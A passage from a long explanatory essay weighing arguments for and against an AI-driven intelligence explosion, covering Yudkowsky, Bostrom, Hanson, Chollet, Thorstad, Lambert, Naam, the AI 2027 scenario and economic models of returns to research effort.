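- **Well above 1, an explosion.** A system rewrites its own software or gets hold of much more hardware, and is soon far more capable, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

Yudkowsky argues for an intelligence explosion partly from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the one from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so there's no sign that improvements to the brain kept getting exponentially harder. This is weak evidence about engineering, since natural selection produces designs very differently from researchers. His better argument is that people have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computing for thousands of years,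 but could never use them to make their brains larger or faster. AI systems could, so the steady growth of the human economy may be a poor guide to how they would develop.

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom expresses much the same question as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once an AI system does most of the work of improving itself, optimization power rises with its ability. If recalcitrance stays the same, a system that is twice as able improves twice as fast, so its ability grows exponentially. If the next improvement is also twice as hard, progress continues at the same pace as before, and if it is four times as hard, progress slows to half that pace.

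Bostrom suggested that recalcitrance might be low around human level, because a system that had just learned to read well could read the whole internet, or spread to far more hardware. That looks less likely now that developers have trained their models on much of the internet and run them in enormous data centres. AI will probably have used up many of these easy gains before it matches people at research, so the case for an explosion depends more on growth in optimization power.

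### The modern version in two steps

Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research, and that workforce then builds better AI systems. The gains can come from more efficient training, better data, better practice environments for models, or better management of the research.

This is closer to Solomonoff's growing community than to Good's single brilliant machine. It doesn't require any system to design a successor by itself, or to be cleverer than the best human researchers, as long as there are enough good systems. Chan and colleagues suggest imagining that AI companies had a tenth as many researchers, or researchers who worked at a tenth of the speed. Progress would probably slow dramatically. That makes it plausible that a much larger workforce would speed progress up, but it doesn't show by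 how much. A company that lost nine-tenths of its researchers would have idle chips, while one that gained ten times as many might not have enough chips to run all their experiments.

A workforce could also grow without getting more intelligent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out that recent mathematical models mostly describe AI researchers becoming cheaper to run, because efficiency is much easier to measure than intelligence. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion. He considers such models something of a lower bound, since the same researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was more useful. Nobody yet has a good model of an explosion in intelligence itself.

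Earlier loops, such as computers helping engineers design better chips, haven't caused an explosion. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagines Intel's engineers having to work with computers from 1998. He doubts that the company's progress would have fallen to anything like its 1998 level. The engineers did the most important thinking with their own brains, which didn't get faster when the chips did.

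In AI research, AI would take over a growing share of that thinking. By Amdahl's law, the larger that share, the more a faster AI speeds up the research as a whole. If software does a fifth of the work of designing a chip, doubling the software's speed makes the whole job only 1.11 times as fast. The same doubling makes the job 1.8 times as fast if software does nine-tenths of the work, and twice as fast if it does all of it. The loop therefore gets stronger as automation advances, even if each improvement in AI is no larger than the one before. Until AI does most of the research, its effect could look modest, as the effect of better design software did at Intel.

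The other difference is delay. A company can use a better model for research almost as soon as it exists, but a better chip design doesn't help until a factory has made the chips.

### Software, chip design and chip production

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three loops by what AI improves. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods. In the chip technology loop, it does the research of companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the materials and build and run the factories. Davidson and colleagues stress that the estimates below are very rough.

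| Loop | Main delay | Chance it could keep accelerating by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make enough chips | About 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

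A loop accelerates if doubling what goes into it more than doubles what comes out. Chip production is the most likely to accelerate because twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many factories, so even a small improvement in the robots would be enough. It is also the slowest loop, and probably the last that AI will take over, since it needs capable robots. AI will probably take over the software loop first, since it may well take over AI research before most other work, and that loop is also the fastest. These estimates leave out regulation, war and other ways people might interfere.

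The last column measures improvement in effective compute, meaning the computing capacity that would have given the same result without the better software or chips. Recently, a thousandfold increase has produced roughly as much improvement as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so a trillionfold increase would equal four such steps. To get the trillion, Davidson and colleagues suppose that the first AI to match top humans takes 100,000 times as much computing to train as a human brain uses in learning, and that software could close that gap and then become another ten million times more efficient. The ten million is little more than a guess, and they say the uncertainty is very wide.

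The loops would add to one another, so if the software loop proved too weak to keep accelerating by itself, a slower explosion might still follow once AI was also improving chips. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of sustained acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three loops. In what they call a bumpy scenario, a software explosion slows after effective compute has grown about a thousandfold. Growth accelerates again later as AI and robots expand the chip industry. Superhuman AI might then come only after a long industrial build-up.

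The delays also make the most sudden scenarios very unlikely. In 2014 Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one in which AI goes from human level to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. Davidson and colleagues point out that training time and limited compute would make a takeoff last months, even under aggressive assumptions. Developers can improve a finished model faster than that, for example through further training or better tools, and AI might shorten the training itself. Still, the time needed for each round of improvement limits how fast a software explosion could be.

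### One year in AI 2027

The best-known detailed picture of a software explosion is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a fictional month-by-month history by a group of forecasters. In it, OpenBrain, an invented American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, builds a series of models called Agents and puts them to work on its own research. The first takes 200 times as much computing to train as GPT-4 did. By mid-2027, according to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Agent-2 and Agent-3 have automated most of OpenBrain's research and made it ten times as fast. They help create Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher.

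Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the story's numbers in *Takeoff Forecast*. They estimate how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next with no help from AI and no added compute, and then how much AI would speed up the work. A speed-up of 5 means one week of research with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it.

| Milestone | Date in the story | Assumed speed-up | Human-only time to the next milestone |
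|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: as good as the best human at the coding in AI research, but faster and cheap to copy | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher: the same for all of AI research | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researchers | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence: vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000 | – |

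An AI counts as a superhuman coder only if a company can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this would make coding about 100 times as fast. They assume that research as a whole would become only five times as fast, because people would still have to choose the experiments and wait for the results.

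After that, progress is fast mainly because AI speeds up the research. Getting from the superhuman researcher to the superintelligent one would take 19 years at human speed, about nine months at 25 times that speed, and four weeks at 250 times. In the story it takes three months, as the speed-up rises along the way. Each milestone takes more research to reach than the last, as one would expect if ideas get harder to find, but the researchers' speed grows faster than the amount of research needed.

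Whether it would do so is the central uncertainty, and the forecast can't resolve it. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for how long the last step would take humans without AI help runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Given a superhuman coder in March 2027, their median date for superintelligence was April 2028, but the 80% range ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100. They acknowledge relying heavily on intuition. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, suggests treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile outcome for speed. In *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), the group made its forecast for the full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because it now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

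Other forecasts of a software explosion are much milder. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Tom Davidson estimated in March 2025 that such an explosion would most likely fit three years of AI progress, and possibly as many as ten, into a single year. Even with three, a government planning for the AI of 2030 might have to deal with it in 2028.

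### What has to be true

For a software explosion, AI has to do nearly all of AI research, including choosing what to try next, or human researchers will limit the pace. Its improvements have to add to the research workforce faster than further improvements get harder to find. Economists describe this condition as returns to research effort, r, above 1. AI also has to make those improvements with roughly the chips that already exist, and each round of improvement has to be short enough that several fit into a year or two. Finally, software has to have enough room to improve that progress doesn't stall while AI is still close to human level.

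These conditions are demanding, but they are weaker than Good's language suggests. Chalmers notes that the proportionality thesis has to hold for only one kind of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. Ord shows that progress could outpace every exponential curve without reaching infinity in a finite time, and he doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. Progress might not even have to keep accelerating. If replacing human researchers with AI made progress ten times as fast and it then stayed at that rate, Davidson and colleagues would still be willing to call the result an intelligence explosion.

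The argument also doesn't depend on intelligence being a single thing. Chalmers restates it in terms of any ability that helps to create systems with more of the same ability, such as programming. Other abilities would then grow only to the extent that they correlate with it. Getting better at programming AI might well make a system better at physics, since both involve a lot of mathematics and careful reasoning, but it would less obviously make the system a wiser judge of what people want.

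## The case that self-improvement would stay gradual

Most sceptics accept that AI can help build better AI, but doubt that this would cause an intelligence explosion. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale, and most of the serious disagreement is about speed and scale. Some sceptics expect AI to improve at a roughly steady pace even when it does much of the research. Others accept that progress could become much faster but don't expect runaway acceleration.

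### One project or a whole economy

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which begins with blog posts from 2008, is about whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson starts with an imaginary company, UberTool, that makes tools for making better tools. It would keep the best ones to itself until it was productive enough to enter and dominate most industries. He asks what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

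The nearest real case Hanson knows of is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could give a team tools for improving its own tools. In 1968 his group demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. The group was years ahead of almost everyone, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have helped it much. He argues that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

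Hanson thinks the size of a leader's advantage depends on the same factors in AI as in lawnmower manufacturing. A lead tends to grow if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if each win makes the next one easier. It tends to shrink if rivals can copy each other, share technical standards or buy parts from one another. He thinks leaked information is the main reason neither farming nor industry produced a single winner.

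Yudkowsky answers that Engelbart's output didn't feed back quickly enough into his team's own abilities. A better AI researcher improves the thinking itself, rather than just saving a researcher some time as a better text editor does. That is a good reason not to treat Engelbart as a precedent for AI, but it doesn't show that the gains would stay with one group, because a system could improve very quickly while rivals copied its methods.

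Several of Yudkowsky and Hanson's side predictions can now be checked. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, rates Hanson's as slightly more accurate overall.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a huge database of hand-written facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Machine learning left it far behind |
| Would brain emulation or AI come first? | Emulation, by a small margin | AI | AI is well ahead |
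| Could AI systems easily share what they had learned? | Yes, once designs converged | Only with great difficulty | Designs converged and sharing became routine |
| Would improvements to one system help others? | Yes, increasingly | Mostly not | Yes |
| Would AI need vast amounts of computing? | Computing would matter a great deal | A 2008 desktop might be enough | Progress has relied on vast amounts |

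What Hanson got right bears more directly on the main dispute than what he got wrong. Yudkowsky expected gains to stay local partly because he thought, wrongly, that different systems would be unable to use one another's ideas. But the result on computing is stronger evidence against the desktop estimate than it is for ranking hardware above algorithms. According to the same assessment, algorithms and data are probably the main obstacles for companies that already have plenty of chips.

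Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his view, because three days of self-play had made centuries of human knowledge of Go unnecessary. Hanson replied that his own view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly. Language models fit Hanson's position better, because developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing, although reinforcement learning has made them less dependent on it.

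Hanson's central forecast concerns a stage that AI hasn't reached, so none of this tests it. His argument also depends on leaks, which a company could try to stop by keeping its best model for its own research. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert published on Interconnects early in 2026, described two or perhaps three companies consolidating their hold on the best models, a situation between a single winner and an open field.

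Hanson expected AI systems, their owners and the surrounding economy to speed one another up, so that the whole economy would grow much faster than it does now. He thought this would be gradual only in the sense that no one would leave everyone else behind.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, objects to the idea that intelligence belongs to a brain or a program by itself. According to his summary of a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", quoted in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and the environment is now what limits human intelligence. If so, a better brain in the same surroundings might achieve little more.

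As evidence, Chollet cites children who grow up without human contact and never acquire language. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method does better than chance across all possible problems. He concludes that intelligence is always specialised. A human brain, for example, is suited to human life and might not survive a few days in an octopus's body.

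Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the research institute where he works. The theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, including worlds without any patterns, where a thousand heads in a row would tell an observer nothing about the next toss. In a world that does have patterns, some methods are more general than others. One simple method, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance that a coin will next land heads as

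(heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2).

Laplace's rule starts by giving heads a probability of one half, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about two-thirds. A rule that always answered 73% would do slightly better for a coin with exactly that bias and much worse for most others. A person is more general than either rule, because a person would notice a coin repeatedly landing heads, tails, tails, while Laplace's rule would settle on a probability of one third for heads. The theorem does not imply that people are the most general predictors possible.

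This answers the argument from the theorem, but Chollet's argument about culture is harder to answer. Yudkowsky argues that children nearly always grow up among other people, so evolution didn't select for brains that could develop alone, which doesn't mean that nobody could design one. Language models have since weakened Chollet's point in a simpler way, because much of the knowledge that he places outside the brain is written down, and a model can learn from a large part of it before starting work. His argument about the environment holds up best, since even a very able researcher has to wait for real-world results to answer some questions.

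Chollet wrote in 2017 that AI systems were "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks", such as playing Go or sorting images. That was accurate then, but it would poorly describe a model that can prove theorems, write software and summarise a contract, even one with uneven abilities.

According to Mind Matters (2018), he also expects intelligence to keep increasing as civilisation and AI advance, but linearly, which is how he thinks science progresses. Science is a natural comparison because it already improves itself, as discoveries lead to better instruments, which lead to more discoveries. Yet by his account, scientific progress has stayed roughly steady despite this feedback and an enormous growth in the number of scientists.

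If he is right about science, feedback alone isn't enough to cause an explosion. But scientific progress has no agreed unit, so progress that looks steady on one measure could be accelerating on another. Scientists' brains also stayed much the same, and their numbers grew far more slowly than the number of AI copies could. The history of science is therefore better evidence that further progress takes increasing effort than evidence of what would happen if the supply of effort suddenly multiplied.

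### How much growth an explosion needs

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He points out that ordinary exponential growth is often too slow for this. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes 20. Many advocates of this claim therefore rely on hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time. In an illustration of Bostrom's, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18.

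Real quantities sometimes follow such a curve for a while and then stop following it. A well-known 1960 model predicted that world population would become infinite in 2026. Growth has slowed instead, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad gives several reasons to expect AI progress to slow down too. Researchers find the easy ideas first, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and physical resources run short. He adds that performance tends to rise far more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but hardly anyone would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

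Thorstad is also right that the philosophical case for sustained growth was thin. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by observing that Turing, who differed only modestly in ability from an average person, designed a computer, while the average person did not. Thorstad answers that this is one example from the start of a field, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Bostrom assumed that AI had been doubling in ability every 18 months with a roughly constant amount of effort. But Thorstad cites economic research showing that keeping chips improving at their usual rate took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

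The weak point in Thorstad's argument is that it doesn't rule out a more modest intelligence explosion. He defeats the claim that intelligence will shoot towards infinity, but a modest explosion only has to compress years of AI progress into months. Ord describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Thorstad's own example of a bottleneck, an algorithm in which a tenth of the work can't go faster, still allows a tenfold speed-up. In AI research, that would mean a decade of progress in a year. The transistor example can also be used against him, because if nobody can say what "33 million times more intelligent" would mean, it is also hard to say that intelligence has grown slowly.

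Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. That seems right for infinite growth, but less so for a tenfold speed-up. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi goes much further. She argues, in a passage quoted in Häggström's *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026), that the forecast is "purely speculative" because nobody knows how to build something smarter than people, so nobody can specify the steps a machine would take to do it. Häggström rightly replies that this argument proves too much. By the same reasoning, nobody could forecast an invention without already knowing how to make it. Not knowing the method is a good reason to be unsure when such a machine might be built, but not to dismiss the possibility.

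### Losses in every cycle

Thorstad argues from growth curves and the history of technology, while Lambert draws on his experience training language models. Lambert expects "lossy self-improvement", in which AI becomes central to its own development but friction reduces the gain from each cycle.

Much of that friction arises because AI can automate only narrow kinds of research. An agent can work all night to lower one number, such as a model's error on a test, but a lower error doesn't guarantee that people will find the model more useful. Good researchers balance many measures at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially in achieving it without damaging the model's other abilities. He remembers similar excitement about AutoML, software that was supposed to find better model designs automatically,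 during his doctorate, and says it never changed his job.

Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four, and some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but Lambert doubts that many could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. He expects AI managers to have the same problem, since copies of one model tend to propose the same things. People also decide which projects get the chips, and he thinks they are unlikely to let an AI system use billions of dollars' worth of computing as it likes.

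In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam estimates from current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that automating all of the research wouldn't remove the diminishing returns. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI had grown 124-fold, but each researcher was running only 1.6 times as many experiments. He also argues that extra agents mainly add speed, getting through many problems sooner, but that on harder problems the benefit of each additional agent shrinks very quickly and may disappear.

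The gap between 124 and 1.6 is a reason not to treat AI activity as progress, but it doesn't measure progress either. If a company's chips limit how many experiments it can run, researchers might sensibly use the extra tokens to choose better experiments and understand the results, and the number of experiments would barely rise. Naam calls his estimate tentative, and his curves for very large groups of agents extrapolate from limited experiments to a billion copies.

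Lambert wrote in March that it would be "nearly impossible" to direct 10,000 AI workers at a single problem. In September OpenAI produced its Navier–Stokes proof, which press reports attribute to a swarm of 10,000 agents. This counts against the strong form of his claim, though mathematics is unusually well suited to swarms, and it is unclear how well a hundred agents would have done.

### Improvement against a fixed target

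Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, a question that the objection about narrow research also raises. A company's research loop includes its models, but also engineers, data, chips and the tests used to decide whether a new model is better. If an agent raises a model's score on a test that people wrote, the improvement is real, but it is measured by a definition of "better" that people supplied.

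*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes bounded self-refinement from open-ended self-improvement. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed, external standard, as when an agent rewrites a program until it passes a given set of tests. In open-ended self-improvement, the system also changes the standard or the process by which it improves. The agent might rewrite the tests, or decide that a different kind of program is worth writing.

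Nearly all of the papers study bounded self-improvement, which companies already use routinely. Chen and colleagues find that it works best where a formal checker can judge the results and worst where a model must judge its own. Models asked to correct their reasoning without outside feedback mostly fail, and can make a good answer worse. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 45 self-improving systems, 69% of which relied on a target that a machine could check, such as a test suite or an answer key. The procedure for making improvements was almost always a fixed program, so it did not improve along with the systems.

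As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the survey misses much of the most advanced work, because it happens inside companies that publish only some of it. Bounded improvement can also still be large. AlphaGo Zero improved against the fixed rules of Go until it played far better than any person. An efficiency explosion could begin in much the same way, with the compute a task needs as the fixed measure. The distinction favours the sceptics only if fixed targets stop being useful before AI has become very capable.

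Salvaggio thinks a closed loop, in which AI systems learn only from their own output, would break down because agents with the same training converge on the same ideas unless they get varied input from outside. This is a reasonable worry about models that learn from their own unchecked writing, but it applies less well to research, where every experiment brings in information the model didn't have.

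But an agent has to use that information, and a study that Salvaggio describes suggests that agents often don't. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and human researchers graded the results. The agents handled the engineering, but they persisted with approaches that had plainly failed when they should have started again. Models may well get better at this. For now, the result is a stronger objection to the explosion argument than the comparison with a microphone, because the study tested something close to actual AI research.

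*Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026) cites the computer scientist Zitong Yang, who identifies the same two gaps: people still choose what to improve, and AI can't yet judge its own results reliably enough. Jeff Clune, whose start-up is trying to build self-improving AI, thinks solutions exist and need only refinement, but he gives self-improving AI a 10% chance of arriving within two years and a 50% chance within five.

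The best answer to these arguments comes from Dwarkesh Patel, who argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI research has many checkable targets, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Progress on a narrow target often helps with other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also works for images and much else. Patel also cites a study he helped to fund, which found that better data explained more of the recent progress in the first stage of training than better model designs did. Most of the data improvements came from filtering text and generating new examples, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

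Patel argues convincingly that AI could speed up much of the research with the targets available now. He is less convincing about who would pick the next target once a model has learned to satisfy the old one without becoming more useful. For now, a person can pick it, which would limit the speed of self-improvement but wouldn't stop it.

### A faster pace without a runaway

Naam wrote in September 2026 that there was no sign of acceleration, but in November METR published an assessment of Anthropic that found one. Salvaggio reports METR's estimate that the company's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Much of the evidence is private, so outsiders can't check it properly, but it is the most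 direct test of the sceptics' view so far.

If METR is right, it is no longer true that there is no acceleration, at least at one company. Chollet's forecast of linear progress would also look doubtful, though he was writing about civilisation as a whole and over a much longer period. A year or two of faster progress would fit Lambert's view. He expected 2026 to feel like "a huge step" as companies used AI throughout their work, and thought the gains would then level off. The main test of his view will be whether they do.

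Naam's main claim also survives, because a feedback loop can double the pace of progress without being strong enough to keep increasing it. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it and that he could be doing the same. Thorstad's thesis is harder to test, because a doubling is far smaller than the growth he argues against, and a few more years of acceleration could still be followed by a slowdown.

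The economist Noah Smith, who published both of Naam's essays, is unsure whether an intelligence explosion will happen and doubts that the answer matters as much as people think. In his introduction to the first essay, he wrote that AI was already superhuman in many respects and that by 2040 it would look "godlike" with or without an explosion.

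## Whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI labour grows

In many fields, keeping up a steady rate of progress takes more and more researchers. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb showed this for computer chips, crops and drugs in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the source of Thorstad's figure for chip research. They found the same pattern in the American economy as a whole. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) calculate from the 2020 study's data that research effort grew by 5.15% a year between 1948 and 2014, while productivity grew by only 1.41% a year. Over the whole period, research effort rose to nearly thirty times its starting level, and productivity to about two and a half times.

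If AI research works the same way, each improvement will make the next one harder to find. But once AI does the research, each improvement will also enlarge the research workforce. Economists can compare the two effects with a fairly simple equation.

### The research equation

Let A stand for the quality of AI software. If this year's methods can train an equally good model with half the compute that last year's methods needed, A has doubled. Let E stand for research labour, meaning the number of researchers or their AI equivalents. The speed at which A rises is then

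dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help at any given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β.

If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves every time A doubles. If β were 0, ideas would never get harder to find.

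For growth to stay steady, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so in the long run each doubling of research labour produces λ/β doublings of A. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort. Dividing the growth rate of A by the growth rate of research effort gives a quick estimate of r. For the American economy that is 1.41 ÷ 5.15, or about 0.27, so research effort has had to double nearly four times for each doubling of productivity.

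While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Under full automation, doubling A also doubles E, because the same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. Writing E = kA, where k is a constant, gives

growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β).

The growth rate now rises with A if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if r is below 1, it falls.

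Chan and colleagues point out that E rises in proportion to A only when the improvements make models cheaper to run. A better training method might instead produce a more capable model, and nobody knows how many extra researchers that added ability would be worth. They assume E rises in proportion to A in this case too, but call the assumption potentially questionable.

Other papers write the same condition differently. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses φ for 1 − β, so its condition is φ + λ > 1. Ord uses r for the whole exponent on A, which is 1 + λ − β in the symbols used here. Ord's r is above 1 exactly when λ/β is, but the two numbers are usually different.

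### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. They assume that the first doubling of A takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace of software progress. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1.40−1.01), or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 3.4 and the third 2.6. Nine doublings take

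4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and AI software improves as much in about five weeks as it now does in a year.

A modest change to λ reverses the result. If λ is 0.81 and β is still 1.01, r is about 0.8 and each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, so the first three take 4.5, 5.2 and 5.9 months.

| λ | β | r | Time for nine doublings | Pace at the end |
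|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 17 months | 11 times the starting pace |
| 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 40.5 months | Same as the starting pace |
| 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 75 months | 0.29 times the starting pace |

Even in the last row, software becomes 512 times as good in a little over six years. The example also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any speed-up when a very large AI workforce first replaces a few thousand people. With r below 1, progress could still become very fast for a while and then slow down.

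In the first row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 19 months. That is impossible, and Chan and colleagues say r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches computational and physical limits. Nobody knows how far away those limits are. The 17-month figure therefore depends on r staying at 1.39 through a 500-fold improvement and on nothing else slowing progress.

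### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues average λ and β over three areas of AI research, using values from Ho and Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the papers published in each area, using a public database that labels papers by subject. They measured progress using earlier estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance had fallen. Those estimates provided only an average rate for each area, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume steady progress.

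Erdil and colleagues had already estimated r for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers have kept unusually good records of its rating through frequent updates. Erdil and colleagues count every gain of about 99 points as a doubling of efficiency. In the most recent estimate, Tadepalli looks mainly at how quickly models have become cheaper to run and divides that by the growth in staff at AI companies.

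| What improved | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of the American economy | 0.25 | – |
| Stockfish | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 (95%) |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 (90%) |
| Reinforcement learning | About 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 (90%) |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 (90%) |
| Efficiency of AI models, mainly in running them | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 (95%) |

The central estimates for AI are all above 1 and far above the figure for the economy, which is some evidence that AI software has been an unusually productive field for research. But only the range for language models excludes values below 1, and that estimate depends heavily on how one measures effort.

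Ho and Whitfill show this with a second method, which measures research effort by OpenAI's staff and computing budget from 2022 to 2025 instead of by published papers. The budget grew about 3.7-fold a year and the staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled each year. If compute counts for two-thirds of the research effort, which is about its share of the spending, these figures put r for language models at about 0.96, whereas the estimate based on papers was well above 1. Neither measure is clearly better, because papers leave out most of what happens inside companies and OpenAI's resources don't account for what it learned from outsiders.

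Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates higher returns, between 1 and 4. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reviews the earlier work by Erdil and colleagues and treats it as inconclusive. That still seems right, because the evidence since then has mostly shifted the central estimates without narrowing the ranges much.

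The low figure for the American economy is also less reliable than it looks. Erdil and colleagues found that the data behind it are only weak evidence that research effort, as Bloom and his co-authors measured it, affected productivity at all. Since few people would conclude from this that research doesn't matter, the measure of effort is probably a poor one. Paper counts could easily be a poor measure of research effort in AI too.

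### Why λ comes out above 1

If λ were 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to believe, since researchers duplicate some of each other's work. In most theoretical models, including Tadepalli's, λ can't exceed 1, and Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic.

The most likely explanation is that the data can't separate λ from β. When effort and software quality both grow at steady rates, a model with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01 fits just as well as one with both numbers halved, because only their ratio affects the fit. Erdil and colleagues found the same problem in the American data, where effort and productivity rise almost in step. For estimating λ and β separately, 67 years of those data provide about as much information as three independent observations. Ho and Whitfill had only one average rate of progress for each area,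 so their separate values probably depend heavily on their starting assumptions.

Leaving out inputs could also raise the estimate of λ. AI companies were buying chips while they were hiring, so a calculation that counts only people or papers attributes the gains from the extra chips to those people or papers.

An unrealistic λ doesn't necessarily make r wrong, but it does affect the timing. r determines whether progress accelerates, and λ − β determines how sharply. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 1, then β is about 0.72, and reaching a tenfold pace takes about 23 months instead of 17. If λ is 0.5, it takes about 44 months. The 17-month estimate therefore looks optimistic about speed, even if the central estimates of r are right.

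### Progress that came from bigger computers

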